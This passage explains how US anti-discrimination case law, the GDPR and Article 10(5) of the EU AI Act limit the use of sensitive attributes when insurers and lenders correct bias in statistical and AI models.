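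Ho and Xiang, writing before the ruling, considered most fairness methods legally risky. They compared adjusting features by group to the University of Michigan's practice of giving minority applicants 20 points out of 150, which the Court had struck down in 2003. As an alternative, they looked to government contracting cases, where courts had allowed numerical remedies if the government had strong evidence of its own past discrimination. The size of the remedy would have to match the harm the institution had caused.

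In the need example, a public insurer would therefore have to show that its own practices had lowered the records of the group A = 1 by 1 point before it could add that point back. It would have no basis for removing the full 3-point gap. The legal standard and the statistical problem both require evidence of how much of the difference is bias and where the bias came from.

### European rules on sensitive data

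In the European Union, a modeller must be legally allowed to hold an attribute before adjusting for it. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other characteristics unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not on this list, so an insurer can record them more easily.

The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for correcting bias. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and hiring tools, process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed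 extending the exception to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk ones.

These conditions suit methods that need the attribute only for fitting. A lender could estimate a postcode correction or fit LEACE on a sample with recorded ethnicity, then delete the ethnicity column and keep only the formula. Subtracting ethnic group means requires the ethnicity of every future applicant, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data.

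Even when an insurer is allowed to process the data, discrimination law still determines whether it may treat people differently. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actual differences in risk. If a car insurer subtracts the average mileage for each sex, it would charge a man and a woman with the same mileage different prices. Averaging out sex avoids this difference.
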